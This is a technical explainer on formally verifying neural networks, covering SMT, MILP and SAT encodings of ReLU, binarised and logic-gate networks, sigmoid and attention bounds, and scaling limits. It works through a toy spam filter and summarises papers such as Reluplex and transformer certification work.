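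| h1 | h2 | Condition | Spam's lead over ham | Spam wins if | Possible messages | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| off | off | x1 ≤ b, b ≤ 1 | −1 | never | 102 | 0 |
| off | on | x1 ≤ b, b > 1 | 1 − 2b | never | 20,919 | 0 |
| on | off | x1 > b, b ≤ 1 | 2·x1 − 2b − 1 | x1 − b > 0.5 | 2,019 | 1,969 |
| on | on | x1 > b, b > 1 | 2·x1 − 4b + 1 | x1 − 2b > −0.5 | 18,981 | 9,006 |

When h1 is off, the spam score is −h2, which is never positive, while the ham score is at least 1. Only the two patterns with h1 on can therefore yield spam. In both of them the winning condition already implies x1 > b, so we can drop that test. The spam predicate over the features alone is

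φ(x, spam) = (b ≤ 1 ∧ x1 − b > 0.5) ∨ (b > 1 ∧ x1 − 2b > −0.5).

For (4, 200), b is above 1 and x1 − 2b = 0, so the predicate is true. The lead is 2·4 − 4·2 + 1 = 1, which matches the direct calculation.

This particular formula gets even shorter. When b ≤ 1, the inequality x1 − b > 0.5 implies x1 − 2b > −0.5, and when b > 1 the implication runs the other way. The filter therefore blocks a message exactly when both inequalities hold:

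(x1 − b > 0.5) ∧ (x1 − 2b > −0.5).

We can't count on this in larger networks, where the inputs with a given label may form many separate regions.

### Two to the power n cases, or one line per unit

Removing the auxiliary variables means enumerating the activation patterns, and n units can have up to 2^n patterns. Keeping the variables avoids this enumeration, and the formula then grows in proportion to the number of weights, because a layer with p inputs and q units adds q equations with up to p weighted terms each and q two-case disjunctions.

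Even small networks have far more on/off patterns of their ReLU units than weights. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) verified networks with five inputs, five outputs and 300 ReLU units in six hidden layers. Each network has 13,000 weights if its hidden layers are equally large, while its 300 units have about 2 × 10^90 possible on/off patterns.

However, many patterns are impossible. In Fang and Serra's example, a network with two inputs and one layer of five hidden units has 12 linear pieces on the unit square, although five units have 32 conceivable patterns. Each unit switches on or off along a straight line, and five lines cut the plane into at most 16 regions. For n lines the maximum is 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2, so a single layer of 300 units with two inputs would produce at most 45,151 regions.

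This limit depends on having few inputs. If a single layer has no more units than inputs, every pattern may be possible, and even a small image has hundreds of inputs. Extra layers also help increase the number of pieces, because a unit in a later layer can switch along a line that bends wherever an earlier unit switches.

### Rewriting a network as a decision tree

Listing the patterns one unit at a time produces a decision tree. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* proves that every feedforward ReLU network has an exactly equivalent tree, and names finding and storing all the regions as the difficulty. For the filter, the tree is:

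```
x1 − b > 0?
    no:  b > 1?
             no:  ham
             yes: ham
    yes: b > 1?
             no:  x1 − b > 0.5?      yes: spam   no: ham
             yes: x1 − 2b > −0.5?    yes: spam   no: ham
```

The first two levels test whether the units are on, and the last compares the scores. Most of the tests involve weighted sums, so this is an oblique tree. It has six leaves, but the shortened predicate shows that three are enough, using a test of x1 − b > 0.5 followed by one of x1 − 2b > −0.5.

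The last tests also show how the tree would represent deeper layers. Suppose the network had a further unit with the input h1 − h2 − 0.5, which is positive exactly when the network predicts spam. In terms of the features, the unit's test would be x1 − b > 0.5 on one branch and x1 − 2b > −0.5 on the other. The tree would have to store both tests, whereas the network would store the unit once.

Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, convert a network into a tree with one level per unit, so the number of nodes can double at every level. For a network with hidden layers of two and three units, the third level has eight nodes. Their method also covers convolutional and recurrent networks, but they say it may still have trouble scaling to tasks such as image recognition.

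The conversion in Chang, Dahlin and colleagues' *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers* (2023) leaves out impossible branches. Before splitting on a unit, it uses linear programming to check whether the inputs that reach the node can make the unit both on and off. If they can't, no split is necessary. Their smallest network has one hidden unit, h = ReLU(x1), and three output scores, 0.001, 0 and h. The resulting tree has three leaves:

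- If x1 ≤ 0, label 1 wins.
- If 0 < x1 ≤ 0.001, the unit is on but label 1 still wins.
- If x1 > 0.001, label 3 wins.

Label 2 never wins. The tree's formula mentions only x1 and the label, while the network's formula also needs a variable for h.

They prove that the tree's size grows only polynomially with the width of the widest hidden layer if the number of inputs, outputs and layers is fixed. But the exponent in their bound is the number of inputs multiplied by the number of layers, including the input and output layers. For an image with 784 pixels, the exponent would be in the thousands, so the guarantee is useful only for networks with very few inputs.

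Their test networks had two or four inputs. One task was to drive an underpowered car up a hill by choosing left, right or no acceleration at each step. To prove that the car reaches the top within T steps, the formula must include T copies of the controller, so removing one hidden variable from each copy can help. Within 60,000 seconds, they could verify the network with one hidden unit for up to 38 steps and its three-leaf tree for up to 64. With a method that handles a few steps at a time, trees made verification up to 21 times faster on the car task and up to twice as fast on the four-input task of balancing a pole on a cart.

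A network can be much smaller than an equivalent tree. *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (Lee and Jaakkola, 2019) shows that M units can represent an oblique tree with 2^M leaves, because many branches share the same units.

### How Reluplex postpones the cases

An SMT solver that receives the ReLU lines as ordinary disjunctions may try all 2^n combinations. Katz and colleagues report that this happens in practice, and that before 2017 specialised tools could handle only very small networks, such as one hidden layer with 10 to 20 units. Their solver, Reluplex, treats ReLU as a basic constraint alongside the linear ones and splits it into cases only when necessary.

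Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. Simplex starts with values that may violate some constraints and repairs them one at a time. Reluplex also lets a unit's output temporarily disagree with its input. Their small example has one input x, two hidden units and one output:

h1 = ReLU(x), h2 = ReLU(−x), output = h1 + h2.

The question is whether an input between 0 and 1 can produce an output between 0.5 and 1. The search starts with every variable at 0:

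1. The output is too small, so the solver raises it to 0.5.
2. The output no longer equals h1 + h2, so the solver raises h1 to 0.5.
3. Unit 1 now has an output of 0.5 but an input of 0, so the solver raises its input to 0.5.
4. The input of unit 1 must equal x, so the solver sets x to 0.5.
5. The input of unit 2 must equal −x, so the solver sets it to −0.5. Its output is already 0, as it should be.

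All the constraints now hold, and x = 0.5 is the answer. The solver never had to ask whether either unit was on. (The paper describes this network as returning its input unchanged. With the printed equations it returns the absolute value, but the two are the same for inputs between 0 and 1.)

Repairs can repeat without reaching a solution, so Reluplex counts the repairs to each unit. After five repairs to the same unit, it splits the problem into one case with the unit on and one with it off. It also derives tighter limits on the variables as it works. If these limits force a unit's input to be positive, or force it to be negative, the unit needs no split. Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting on about 10% of the units, the new limits determined whether each of the others was on or off.

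A contradiction in one case can rule out many more. Suppose a solver is looking for a spam message and assumes that both units of the filter, h1 and h2, are off. This leads to a contradiction, which remains even if we drop the assumption about h2. "h1 is off" is therefore enough to exclude two of the four patterns. A set of contradictory constraints is called a minimal unsat core if removing any one of them would end the contradiction. *MUC-G4* (Li and Li, 2025) saves these cores when verifying a network. If someone later compresses the network by rounding its weights or deleting units, the method first checks whether the old cores are still contradictory, which can save much of the search.

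Katz and colleagues verified networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network takes measurements such as the distance and angle to another aircraft and scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. Katz and colleagues proved, for example, that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" in certain situations with another aircraft directly ahead. These networks choose the advice with the *lowest* score, so the label predicate must reverse the comparisons used for argmax. Otherwise, the proofs would be about the worst advice instead of the best.

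### Stable units need no cases

A ReLU unit is stable if it is on for all inputs under consideration or off for all of them. We can then replace its disjunction with h = z if the unit is on, or h = 0 if it is off. Robustness questions often concern a small region around one input, where many units may be stable.

Suppose x1 and b can each vary by 0.1 around (4, 2). Allowing fractions of a link keeps the arithmetic simple, and a proof for the larger set of inputs also covers the real messages. The weighted sums then have these ranges:

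z1 = x1 − b is between 1.8 and 2.2

z2 = b − 1 is between 0.9 and 1.1

Both units stay on, so only the last row of the pattern table applies. Spam's lead is 2·x1 − 4b + 1, which is smallest when x1 = 3.9 and b = 2.1:

7.8 − 8.4 + 1 = 0.4.

The lead stays positive, so this one inequality proves that the label can't change.

If x1 and b can each vary by 0.5 instead, z1 is between 1 and 3 and z2 is between 0.5 and 1.5. Both units are still on, but the smallest lead is now 7 − 10 + 1 = −2, at (3.5, 2.5). A message can't have 3.5 links, but a real message with four links can also change label in this region. Its lead falls to zero at b = 2.25, so the sender can get it delivered by waiting 25 days. In general, if x1 and b can each vary by δ and both units stay on, the smallest lead is 1 − 6δ, so the proof works for any δ below 1/6.

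Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, measured how common stable units are. In classifiers of handwritten digits, they let the brightness of each pixel change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. In one network, an average of only 312 of the 48,064 units could be on for some of these changes and off for others. The developers had trained this network to resist such changes, which may have made more of its units stable.

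The number of units that might switch predicted the difficulty of verification better than the total number of units did. Two networks with the same architecture had 4,804 units each, but because they were trained differently, one had 121 units that might switch and the other had 546. Verification took an average of 3.5 seconds per image for the first network and 136 seconds for the second. The units that might switch may not explain the whole difference, because the solver could also rule out more rival labels for the first network by showing that each one's highest possible score was below another label's lowest.

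### The MILP version

Several groups published MILP encodings of ReLU networks in 2017 and 2018. Each unit that isn't stable gets a variable a that is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. The encoding also needs numbers l and u such that the unit's weighted sum z always lies between them. Tjeng and colleagues use four inequalities:

h ≥ 0

h ≥ z

h ≤ u·a

h ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

If a = 1, the last line becomes h ≤ z. Together with h ≥ z this gives h = z, and since h ≥ 0, z can't be negative. If a = 0, the third line becomes h ≤ 0, so h = 0, and since h ≥ z, z can't be positive. In each case the other upper bound on h has no effect, because z lies between l and u. When z is exactly 0, a can take either value and the output is 0 either way.

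Over the filter's whole feature space, x1 and b both range from 0 to 20. The bounds are therefore −20 and 20 for z1, and −1 and 19 for z2:

h1 ≥ 0, h1 ≥ x1 − b, h1 ≤ 20·a1, h1 ≤ x1 − b + 20·(1 − a1)

h2 ≥ 0, h2 ≥ b − 1, h2 ≤ 19·a2, h2 ≤ b − 1 + (1 − a2)

To find the nearest ham message to (4, 200), we add the constraint 2·h1 − h2 ≤ h2 + 1 and minimise the distance, as with tree ensembles. If the number of links and the age in days must be whole numbers, the answer is (4, 225), the same 25-day wait as before.

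### Why the bounds should be tight

Bounds that are too narrow make the encoding wrong. If we set u = 1 for h1, the inequalities force x1 − b ≤ 1, which excludes the message (4, 200). A result of "no solution" would then prove nothing about that message.

Bounds that are too wide keep the encoding correct but make the search harder. A MILP solver usually starts by letting a take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into an easy linear program. With fractional values of a, the four inequalities allow h to be as large as

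u·(z − l)/(u − l).

Suppose x1 and b can each vary by 1.5 around (4, 2), so z1 lies between −1 and 5. At z1 = 2 the true output is 2, and the linear program allows up to 5·3/6 = 2.5. With the bounds −20 and 20 for the whole feature space, it allows up to 20·22/40 = 11. An output of 11 would change the scores drastically, and the solver may have to split into the cases a = 0 and a = 1 to rule it out. Tjeng and colleagues note that the four inequalities give the tightest possible linear program if l and u are all we know about z.

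Very wide bounds also cause rounding problems. If u is 1,000,000 and the solver's tolerance lets it accept a = 0.000001 as 0, then h ≤ u·a allows an output of 1 from a unit that is supposed to be off. Fang and Serra suggest indicator constraints, which many modern solvers accept. With these, the user specifies that a = 0 implies h ≤ 0 and leaves the choice of constants to the solver.

Interval arithmetic is a quick way to find bounds. It computes the smallest and largest value of each weighted sum from the ranges of its inputs. If the permitted inputs form a box, the bounds are exact for the first layer. In later layers they can be too wide because interval arithmetic ignores how the units' values are related. Let x1 and b vary by 0.5 again, and suppose a second-layer unit has the input 2 − h1 − h2. The range of h1 is 1 to 3 and that of h2 is 0.5 to 1.5, so interval arithmetic gives −2.5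 to 0.5, and the unit might be on. But h1 = x1 − b and h2 = b − 1, so their sum is x1 − 1. The true range is therefore −1.5 to −0.5, and the unit is always off. Linear programming finds this range because it uses both equations, but it takes longer.

Tjeng and colleagues start with interval arithmetic and use linear programming only for units that might still switch. Once they know that a unit is stable, they stop refining its bounds. They tested the value of each improvement on a digit classifier with 4,804 units by removing it and leaving the others in place:

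| Version | Average time per image |
|---|---:|
| All improvements | 3.5 s |
| Linear programming for every bound | 7.8 s |
| Bounds for all possible images instead of the permitted changes | 58 s |
| One constant for both bounds, the larger of −l and u | 4,598 s |

The third row excludes about an hour of initial work, whose results the solver can reuse for every image. Several earlier encodings used a single constant for both bounds, as in the last row. For the unit with bounds −1 and 5, this means replacing −1 with −5, which raises the highest output the linear program allows at z1 = 2 from 2.5 to 3.5. Most of the 4,598 seconds went into computing bounds, since a loose constraint in one layer also loosens the bounds in later layers. With all the improvements, the method could handle a network with 107,496 units.

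### Convolution and max pooling

Image classifiers often contain convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image. Each result is still a weighted sum, so it needs one linear equation like any other. With four inputs and a window of two, for example, weights w1 and w2 give

z1 = w1·x1 + w2·x2

z2 = w1·x2 + w2·x3

z3 = w1·x3 + w2·x4.

Monke and colleagues write the whole layer as one large matrix in which the weights repeat and most other entries are zero. Average pooling, skip connections and, after training, batch normalisation are also linear. Reluplex was tested on fully connected networks, and *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) builds on it to provide a verification framework for convolutional ones.

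Max pooling keeps the largest value in each window. In an SMT formula, the output y must be at least as large as every value in the window and equal to one of them:

(y ≥ v1) ∧ (y ≥ v2) ∧ … ∧ (y = v1 ∨ y = v2 ∨ …).

A tree needs up to d(d − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons for a window of d values, or six for a window of two by two pixels. The MILP version has a 0-or-1 variable for each value, and exactly one of these variables must be 1, marking the value that y equals.

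Tight bounds also simplify the encoding of max pooling. Suppose the four values in a window have the ranges 0 to 1, 0.5 to 2, 1 to 3, and 2.5 to 4. The maximum is always at least 2.5, so the encoder can ignore the first two values, which never exceed 2. If the third range shrank to 1 to 2.4, only the fourth value could be the maximum, and the encoder could replace the pooling step with an equation setting the output equal to that value.

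## Binarised networks, smooth activations and attention

A network of ReLU units needs linear arithmetic, with an "or" for every unit that can switch between active and inactive. If all weights and hidden values are +1 or −1, the network needs only true-or-false variables, and a SAT solver can handle it. Linear arithmetic can't exactly express a sigmoid in a hidden layer or the attention step of a language model, so verifiers usually bound these functions above and below with simpler constraints.

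### Binarised units count agreements

Developers use binarised networks on phones and embedded devices because they need little memory and computation. *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2017) gave an exact translation of such networks into SAT, and another group independently published one at about the same time.

Suppose a unit of a binarised message filter has five yes-or-no inputs, with +1 for yes and −1 for no:

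| Input | Weight | Answer that agrees with the weight |
|---|---:|---|
| More than two links | +1 | yes |
| Account under 30 days old | +1 | yes |
| Has an attachment | +1 | yes |
| Sender is in the address book | −1 | no |
| Reply to an earlier message | −1 | no |

An input multiplied by its weight gives +1 if the two agree and −1 if they don't. With k agreements, the weighted sum is therefore k − (5 − k) = 2k − 5. The unit then adds a constant and applies batch normalisation, which shifts and rescales the result by numbers that no longer change after training. It outputs +1 if the final value z is at least zero. For example, take

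y = (2k − 5) − 0.5

z = 0.8·(y − 1.1)/2 − 0.2.

Then z ≥ 0 means y ≥ 1.6, which means 2k − 5 ≥ 2.1, or k ≥ 3.55. Since k is a whole number, the unit outputs +1 exactly when at least four of the five answers agree. All the decimals have collapsed into the threshold 4. (If the scaling factor 0.8 were negative, the inequality would turn round and the unit would require *at most* some number of agreements.)

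A SAT solver needs this count written as clauses. Let l1 to l5 be true when the corresponding answers agree, and let v be true when the unit outputs +1. At least four of the five are true exactly when no two are false, so ten clauses of the form ¬v ∨ li ∨ lj encode that v implies the count, and five other clauses encode the converse. This is manageable for five inputs, but 100 inputs with a threshold of 50 require about 10^29 clauses in each direction.

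Narodytska and colleagues avoid this with a sequential counter, which keeps a running total in auxiliary variables. The variable r(i, j) is true when at least j of the first i literals are true:

r(i, j) ⇔ r(i − 1, j) ∨ (li ∧ r(i − 1, j − 1)).

In words, the total has reached j if it had already done so, or if it stood at j − 1 or more and the next literal is true. For a message that agrees on everything except the age of the account, the counter fills up like this:

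| i | li | At least 1 | At least 2 | At least 3 | At least 4 |
|---:|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | false | false |
| 2 | false | true | false | false | false |
| 3 | true | true | true | false | false |
| 4 | true | true | true | true | false |
| 5 | true | true | true | true | true |

The bottom right entry is the unit's output. Each variable takes at most four clauses to define, so the unit with 100 inputs now needs about 5,000 variables and 20,000 clauses.

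Comparing two labels' scores also reduces to counting, because inputs with the same weight for both labels cancel out. The encoding has a variable d(i, j) that is true when label i scores at least as much as label j, and label i wins if d(i, j) is true for every j. The paper's general formula reverses the indices and would select the lowest score, but its worked example has them in the right order. The encoding assumes that no two scores tie. A tied input would have to receive two labels at once, so the formula would exclude it and miss any attack that used it. Ties should be rare because the scores include real-valued constants.

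Narodytska and colleagues tested networks with four hidden layers, one of 200 units and three of 100, on handwritten digits. The networks were 95.7% accurate on ordinary digits but about 70% accurate on rotated digits and on digits with photographs behind them. The formulas averaged 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses. With five minutes per image and changes of at most one grey level per pixel, the SAT solver reached an answer for 180 of 200 ordinary digits, compared with 130 for an integer programming solver.

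They also tried splitting the network after its first block. One solver call finds values that the first block could output, and another checks whether the rest of the network turns them into a wrong label. If it doesn't, the second call identifies which of those values were enough to prevent it, and the search then skips every input that produces them. With this method, the results for the digits with photographs were:

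| Largest change per pixel | Proved robust | Attack found | Undecided |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 grey level | 138 | 53 | 9 |
| 3 grey levels | 21 | 98 | 81 |
| 5 grey levels | 4 | 112 | 84 |

### Networks made of logic gates

A logic-gate network doesn't even need counters in its hidden layers. Each unit is a gate with two true-or-false inputs, and it computes one of the 16 possible Boolean functions of them. The wiring is random and never changes. During training each gate is a weighted mixture of all 16 functions, so that ordinary training methods can adjust the weights, and afterwards it keeps just one. The translation is then almost immediate. A gate c = a ∧ b, for instance, becomes

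(¬c ∨ a) ∧ (¬c ∨ b) ∧ (c ∨ ¬a ∨ ¬b),

and no gate needs more than four clauses.

Each label has its own block of output gates, and its score is the number of gates in the block that output true. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (Kresse, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compares scores by passing each block through a sorting circuit like the one that counts a forest's votes. If ham's block is 01101 and spam's is 10001, sorting gives 11100 and 11000. Every position that is true for spam is also true for ham, so ham scores at least as much as spam. The third position is true only for ham, so ham scores strictly more. Unlike NumPy's argmax, the encoding gives a tie to the last of the tied labels.

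The printed encoding requires label c to win if the variable w_c is true, but it does not require any of these variables to be true. A solver could therefore set them all to false and report any two similar inputs as receiving different labels. The code probably includes the missing condition, because the solver returned "unsat" in the experiments.

Those experiments tested whether two people who differ only in a sensitive attribute, such as gender or ethnicity, can receive different labels when the network is confident about one of them. Confidence means the winning label's share of all the true output bits. A binary search finds the lowest confidence above which no such pair exists. Kresse and colleagues used five tables of data about people, with 7 to 16 features, and three-layer networks with up to 300 gates per layer. Every search finished within eight hours except on the German Credit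 data, where most networks with more than 100 gates per layer timed out.

Even the smallest logic gate networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks in an earlier verification study, or more accurate, except on one dataset that needed over 100 gates per layer. But those ordinary networks were small enough for an SMT solver to handle, so we can't tell from this comparison how logic gate networks would do against the best available models. On census data, networks with 300 output gates were more accurate than those with 150 (83.4% against 82.6%) but took much longer to verify. Adding gates to the earlier layers hardly affected verification time.

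### Sigmoid, tanh and GELU units

We could drop a sigmoid at the end of a model because it preserves the order of its inputs, which was all we needed to determine the label. A sigmoid in a hidden layer feeds its actual value into later sums, so we would have to describe that value exactly. We can do this for ReLU with a choice between linear constraints, but no such choice describes a sigmoid exactly.

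The sigmoid does always increase, though. If z lies between 1 and 2, then h lies between sigmoid(1) and sigmoid(2). Albarghouthi's textbook uses this to enclose the curve in a staircase of boxes, with one implication per step:

(1 ≤ z ≤ 2) ⇒ (0.731 ≤ h ≤ 0.881).

The lower limit is rounded down and the upper one up, so the true value is always inside. Here is a version of the message filter with two sigmoid units, where b is again the account age in hundreds of days:

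h1 = sigmoid(x1 − b)

h2 = sigmoid(b − 1)

S(spam) = 2·h1

S(ham) = h2 + 0.8

The message (4, 200) scores 1.76 for spam and 1.53 for ham. Suppose the sender can wait up to 40 days. The input to h1 then lies between 1.6 and 2 and the input to h2 between 1 and 1.4, so both are on the step from 1 to 2. The solver can set h1 and h2 to any values in that step's box, such as h1 = 0.75 and h2 = 0.85 for an account 220 days old. These values give scores of 1.5 for spam and 1.65 for ham, so the solver reports an attack. But when we run the filter on this message, h1 is 0.858 and h2 is 0.769, and the message still scores higher for spam, 1.72 to 1.57.

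Halving the width of the steps removes the false alarm. Now h1 is at least 0.817 and h2 is at most 0.818, so spam scores at least 1.634 and ham at most 1.618. The solver returns "unsat", and the proof also holds for the real filter.

With an over-approximation, the label predicates overlap. At 220 days with the wider steps, both the spam formula and the ham formula have solutions, so a solution shows only that the filter *might* output that label. To prove that a message stays spam, we have to show that the ham formula has no solution.

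Tanh also always increases, so the same method works. GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU used in GPT-2, falls to about −0.17 at z = −0.75 and then rises, so it needs one staircase on each side of the minimum.

Bounding a sigmoid to within 0.01 takes 100 steps, so one sigmoid unit has 100 cases, compared with two for a ReLU. Pulina and Tacchella's early encoding approximated sigmoids with straight pieces and, according to Narodytska and colleagues, could handle only networks with around 20 hidden units. Newer verifiers often start with one sloping line above the curve and one below it, and split the range only if the proof fails. The winner of the competition described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) works this way and accepts sigmoids, tanh and transformers.

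### Why the softmax inside attention has to stay

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, represent each token as a list of numbers. From these lists an attention head computes a query q, a key k and a value v for each token. The score of token j is the product q·kj of the current token's query and token j's key, up to a fixed scaling. Softmax turns the scores into weights a1, a2, …, and the head outputs

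a1·v1 + a2·v2 + ….

Suppose two tokens have values 1 and −3. Scores of 2 and 1 give weights of 0.73 and 0.27 and an output of −0.08. Scores of 2 and 0 give weights of 0.88 and 0.12 and an output of 0.52. The order of the scores is the same in both cases, but the output changes sign, which could switch a unit in the next layer on or off.

The exponential is one difficulty with attention, and products of variables are another. In the networks so far, every product was a fixed weight times a variable. Attention multiplies the query by the key and the weight aj by the value vj, and all four depend on the input. Replacing softmax with something simpler would leave these products in place.

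Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, proves that the product of query and key is what makes the problem hard. When the query can vary within a box, finding a head's worst-case output is NP-hard with just two tokens. When the query is fixed, an algorithm can find the exact answer in polynomial time, softmax included. To see why, let hj be the quantity of interest in token j's value and ask whether the head's output can exceed some number r. Multiplying by the softmax denominator turns the question into

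(sum over j of e^(sj)·(hj − r)) > 0.

If the query is fixed, each term depends on only one token, so we can maximise the terms separately and add the results. We can't do this when the query varies, because all the terms share it and the best query for one may be bad for another. Tree ensembles were hard for much the same reason, since their trees share features.

### Bounds on softmax

A verifier that can't represent softmax exactly can still enclose it. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, compare several ways to do this, all of which start from known limits on the differences between scores. They write the first weight as

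p1 = 1/(1 + e^(x2 − x1) + e^(x3 − x1) + …).

The simplest bounds are constants, found by putting the largest and smallest possible differences into this formula. Linear bounds enclose each exponential between a chord and a tangent, and do the same for the reciprocal. The paper's new bounds replace only some of the curves with straight lines. One pair keeps the sum of exponentials and the reciprocal unchanged wherever their curvature suits the bound, and another pair starts from the logarithm of the sum.

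Take two scores whose difference x2 − x1 can be anything from −2 to 2. When the scores are equal, the true weight is 0.5, and the formulas give:

| Bounds | Lower | Upper |
|---|---:|---:|
| Constant | 0.119 | 0.881 |
| Linear | 0.206 | 0.912 |
| Exponential and reciprocal | 0.210 | 0.790 |
| Logarithm of the sum | 0.324 | 0.665 |

At this point the linear upper bound is worse than the constant one, so a verifier should use both. The curved bounds are tighter, but they need a solver for convex problems. Such a solver can use them because the lower bounds are convex and the upper bounds are concave, so the region between them is convex. With more than two scores, the logarithmic lower bound is not always the better of the two curved lower bounds, though it usually was in Wei and colleagues' numerical tests.

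Adding the constraint that the weights sum to one also helps. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example with three weights in the ranges 0.5 to 0.7, 0.3 to 0.5 and 0.2 to 0.4. The ranges alone allow the second weight to equal the first. But the lower limits already sum to one, so the weights must be exactly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

Even with good bounds on every step, a verifier loses accuracy when it treats the steps separately, as interval arithmetic does in ReLU networks. Ataei instead bounds a whole attention head at once and proves that the error shrinks with the square of the permitted change, so halving the change cuts the error to about a quarter. On every head of GPT-2 small, these bounds were tighter than those from a leading method based on linear bounds, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized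 Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, keep step-by-step bounds but make them adjustable, which let them verify many cases that earlier methods could not.

### How large a transformer can be

Zhang and colleagues report checking GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) from input to output, and know of no earlier checks at that size. On the 355-million-parameter version, they certified 41.1% of cases, taking about 45 minutes each, while attacks had found no problem in 90.9%.

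These results are weaker than the proofs for ReLU networks in two ways. First, the method replaces the layers below the one it is examining with a linear approximation, and it estimates the error of that approximation by sampling and multiplying by a safety factor of 2. No counterexample appeared in 450 tests, but the estimate is not a guaranteed bound. A strict bound is available but is far looser. Second, the results cover only tiny changes to the numbers that represent each token. The radii of 0.001 to 0.002 are only 3–7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so they are too small to include any actual change of wording.

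In the same month, Ladner and Althoff (2026) wrote in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* that verifiers do not yet scale to a full language model. They checked GPT-2 one layer at a time to find how far the simplified networks that researchers use to interpret a layer can deviate from it. Such checks can be joined into a proof about the whole model only if everything that one block can output lies within the set of inputs for which the next block was checked. This condition did not hold, and for one of the simplified networks at layer 6, the checked set was about five times too small.

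Another approach is to change the model to suit the solver. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (May 2026) replaces softmax with sparsemax, which is piecewise linear. For two scores, the first weight is (1 + s1 − s2)/2, cut off at 0 and 1. The paper also restricts its claims to a declared set of prompts and a few candidate tokens. At the scale of GPT-2, it verifies one behaviour, closing quotation marks, in a specially constructed component rather than the mechanism the original model learned. For unmodified language models, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) still describes SMT solvers as applicable only to small networks.

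A better verifier would not always produce a proof, because the property may be false. For example, when Ladner and Althoff replaced one word in a sentence with a synonym, GPT-2's next-token prediction changed 21% of the time.

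## The cost of solving the formulas as models grow

A formula's length is only loosely related to the time a solver needs for it. Auxiliary variables keep the length roughly proportional to the size of the model, but solving time depends on how many cases the solver must distinguish, and one more hidden unit can double that number. Narodytska and colleagues used a SAT solver to solve formulas with millions of clauses within minutes, while Karimi and colleagues waited hours for networks whose formulas would fit on a page or two.

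### Turning a 3-SAT formula into a ReLU network

The classifier decision problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, as it is for tree ensembles, and we can again show that it is hard by translating 3-SAT formulas, this time into networks. The SAT ReLU benchmark uses such a translation. According to Ladner and colleagues, it turns a formula with v variables and c clauses into a network with v inputs, one hidden layer of c + 2v units and two outputs, y1 and y2. The formula is satisfiable exactly when some input gives y1 ≥ 1 and y2 ≤ 0.

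Here is one way to choose the weights. Each input lies between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. Every clause gets one unit, which computes ReLU(1 − the sum of the clause's literals), and a negated literal such as ¬b counts as 1 − b. For the clause a ∨ ¬b ∨ d, this is

ReLU(1 − a − (1 − b) − d) = ReLU(b − a − d).

If the inputs are all 0 or 1, the unit outputs 1 when the clause is false and 0 when it is true. We set y1 to 1 minus the sum of the clause units' outputs, so y1 equals 1 exactly when every clause is true.

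Fractions would spoil this. If every input is 0.5, the three literals of each clause add up to 1.5 and all the clause units output 0, even if the formula is unsatisfiable. The network therefore needs two more units for each variable x, combined as

ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1).

This term is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1, and positive in between. We set y2 to the sum of these terms, so y2 ≤ 0 holds only if every input is 0 or 1.

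For example, (a ∨ ¬b ∨ d) ∧ (¬a ∨ b ∨ ¬d) has three variables and two clauses, which gives eight hidden units:

| Input (a, b, d) | Clause units | y1 | y2 | Meets both conditions? |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| (0, 1, 0) | 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | no, a clause is false |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0, 0 | 1 | 1.5 | no, the inputs are fractions |

We can also state this as a question about labels. Since y1 is never above 1 and y2 is never below 0, both conditions hold exactly when y1 − y2 = 1. If one label has the score y1 − y2, its rival has a constant score of 1, and the first label wins ties, then some input receives the first label exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

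The problem is easy for logistic regression when features are real-valued, but it stays hard for the neural network because the 2v extra units restrict the features to 0 and 1.

### What worst-case hardness predicts

No known method is fast on every network, but we can conclude little from this about a particular trained network, because nobody trains networks to represent difficult 3-SAT formulas.

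Even networks built from 3-SAT formulas vary a lot in how hard they are to solve. The SAT ReLU benchmark contains 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable random formulas, with 2 to 100 variables and between one and five clauses per variable. Random 3-SAT formulas are typically hardest at around 4.3 clauses per variable. With far fewer clauses, almost any formula has many solutions and a solver soon finds one.

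The number of unstable units gives a more useful limit. Once we know whether each unit is on or off, the remaining problem is a linear program. With k unstable units, we therefore need to solve at most 2^k linear programs. For ten unstable units, that is at most 1,024, even if the network has millions of stable ones. In the construction above, each input ranges from 0 to 1, and every unit is unstable except the v units of the form ReLU(x). A formula with 100 variables and 500 clauses thus gives 600 unstable units out of 700.

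### One query, four kinds of model

Karimi and colleagues ran the same query on four kinds of model in 2020, using the general-purpose solver Z3 for all of them. The query was to find the nearest input with the favourable label. The table gives the mean time per person in seconds, with distance measured as the average scaled change over all features and a tolerance of 0.001:

| Data | Inputs after encoding | Logistic regression | Decision tree | Random forest | Network |
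|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Adult (income) | 51 | 3.6 | 9.6 | 56 | 34,101 |
| Credit | 20 | 10.6 | 7.6 | 41 | 3,304 |
| COMPAS (bail) | 7 | 0.3 | 5.7 | 11 | 180 |

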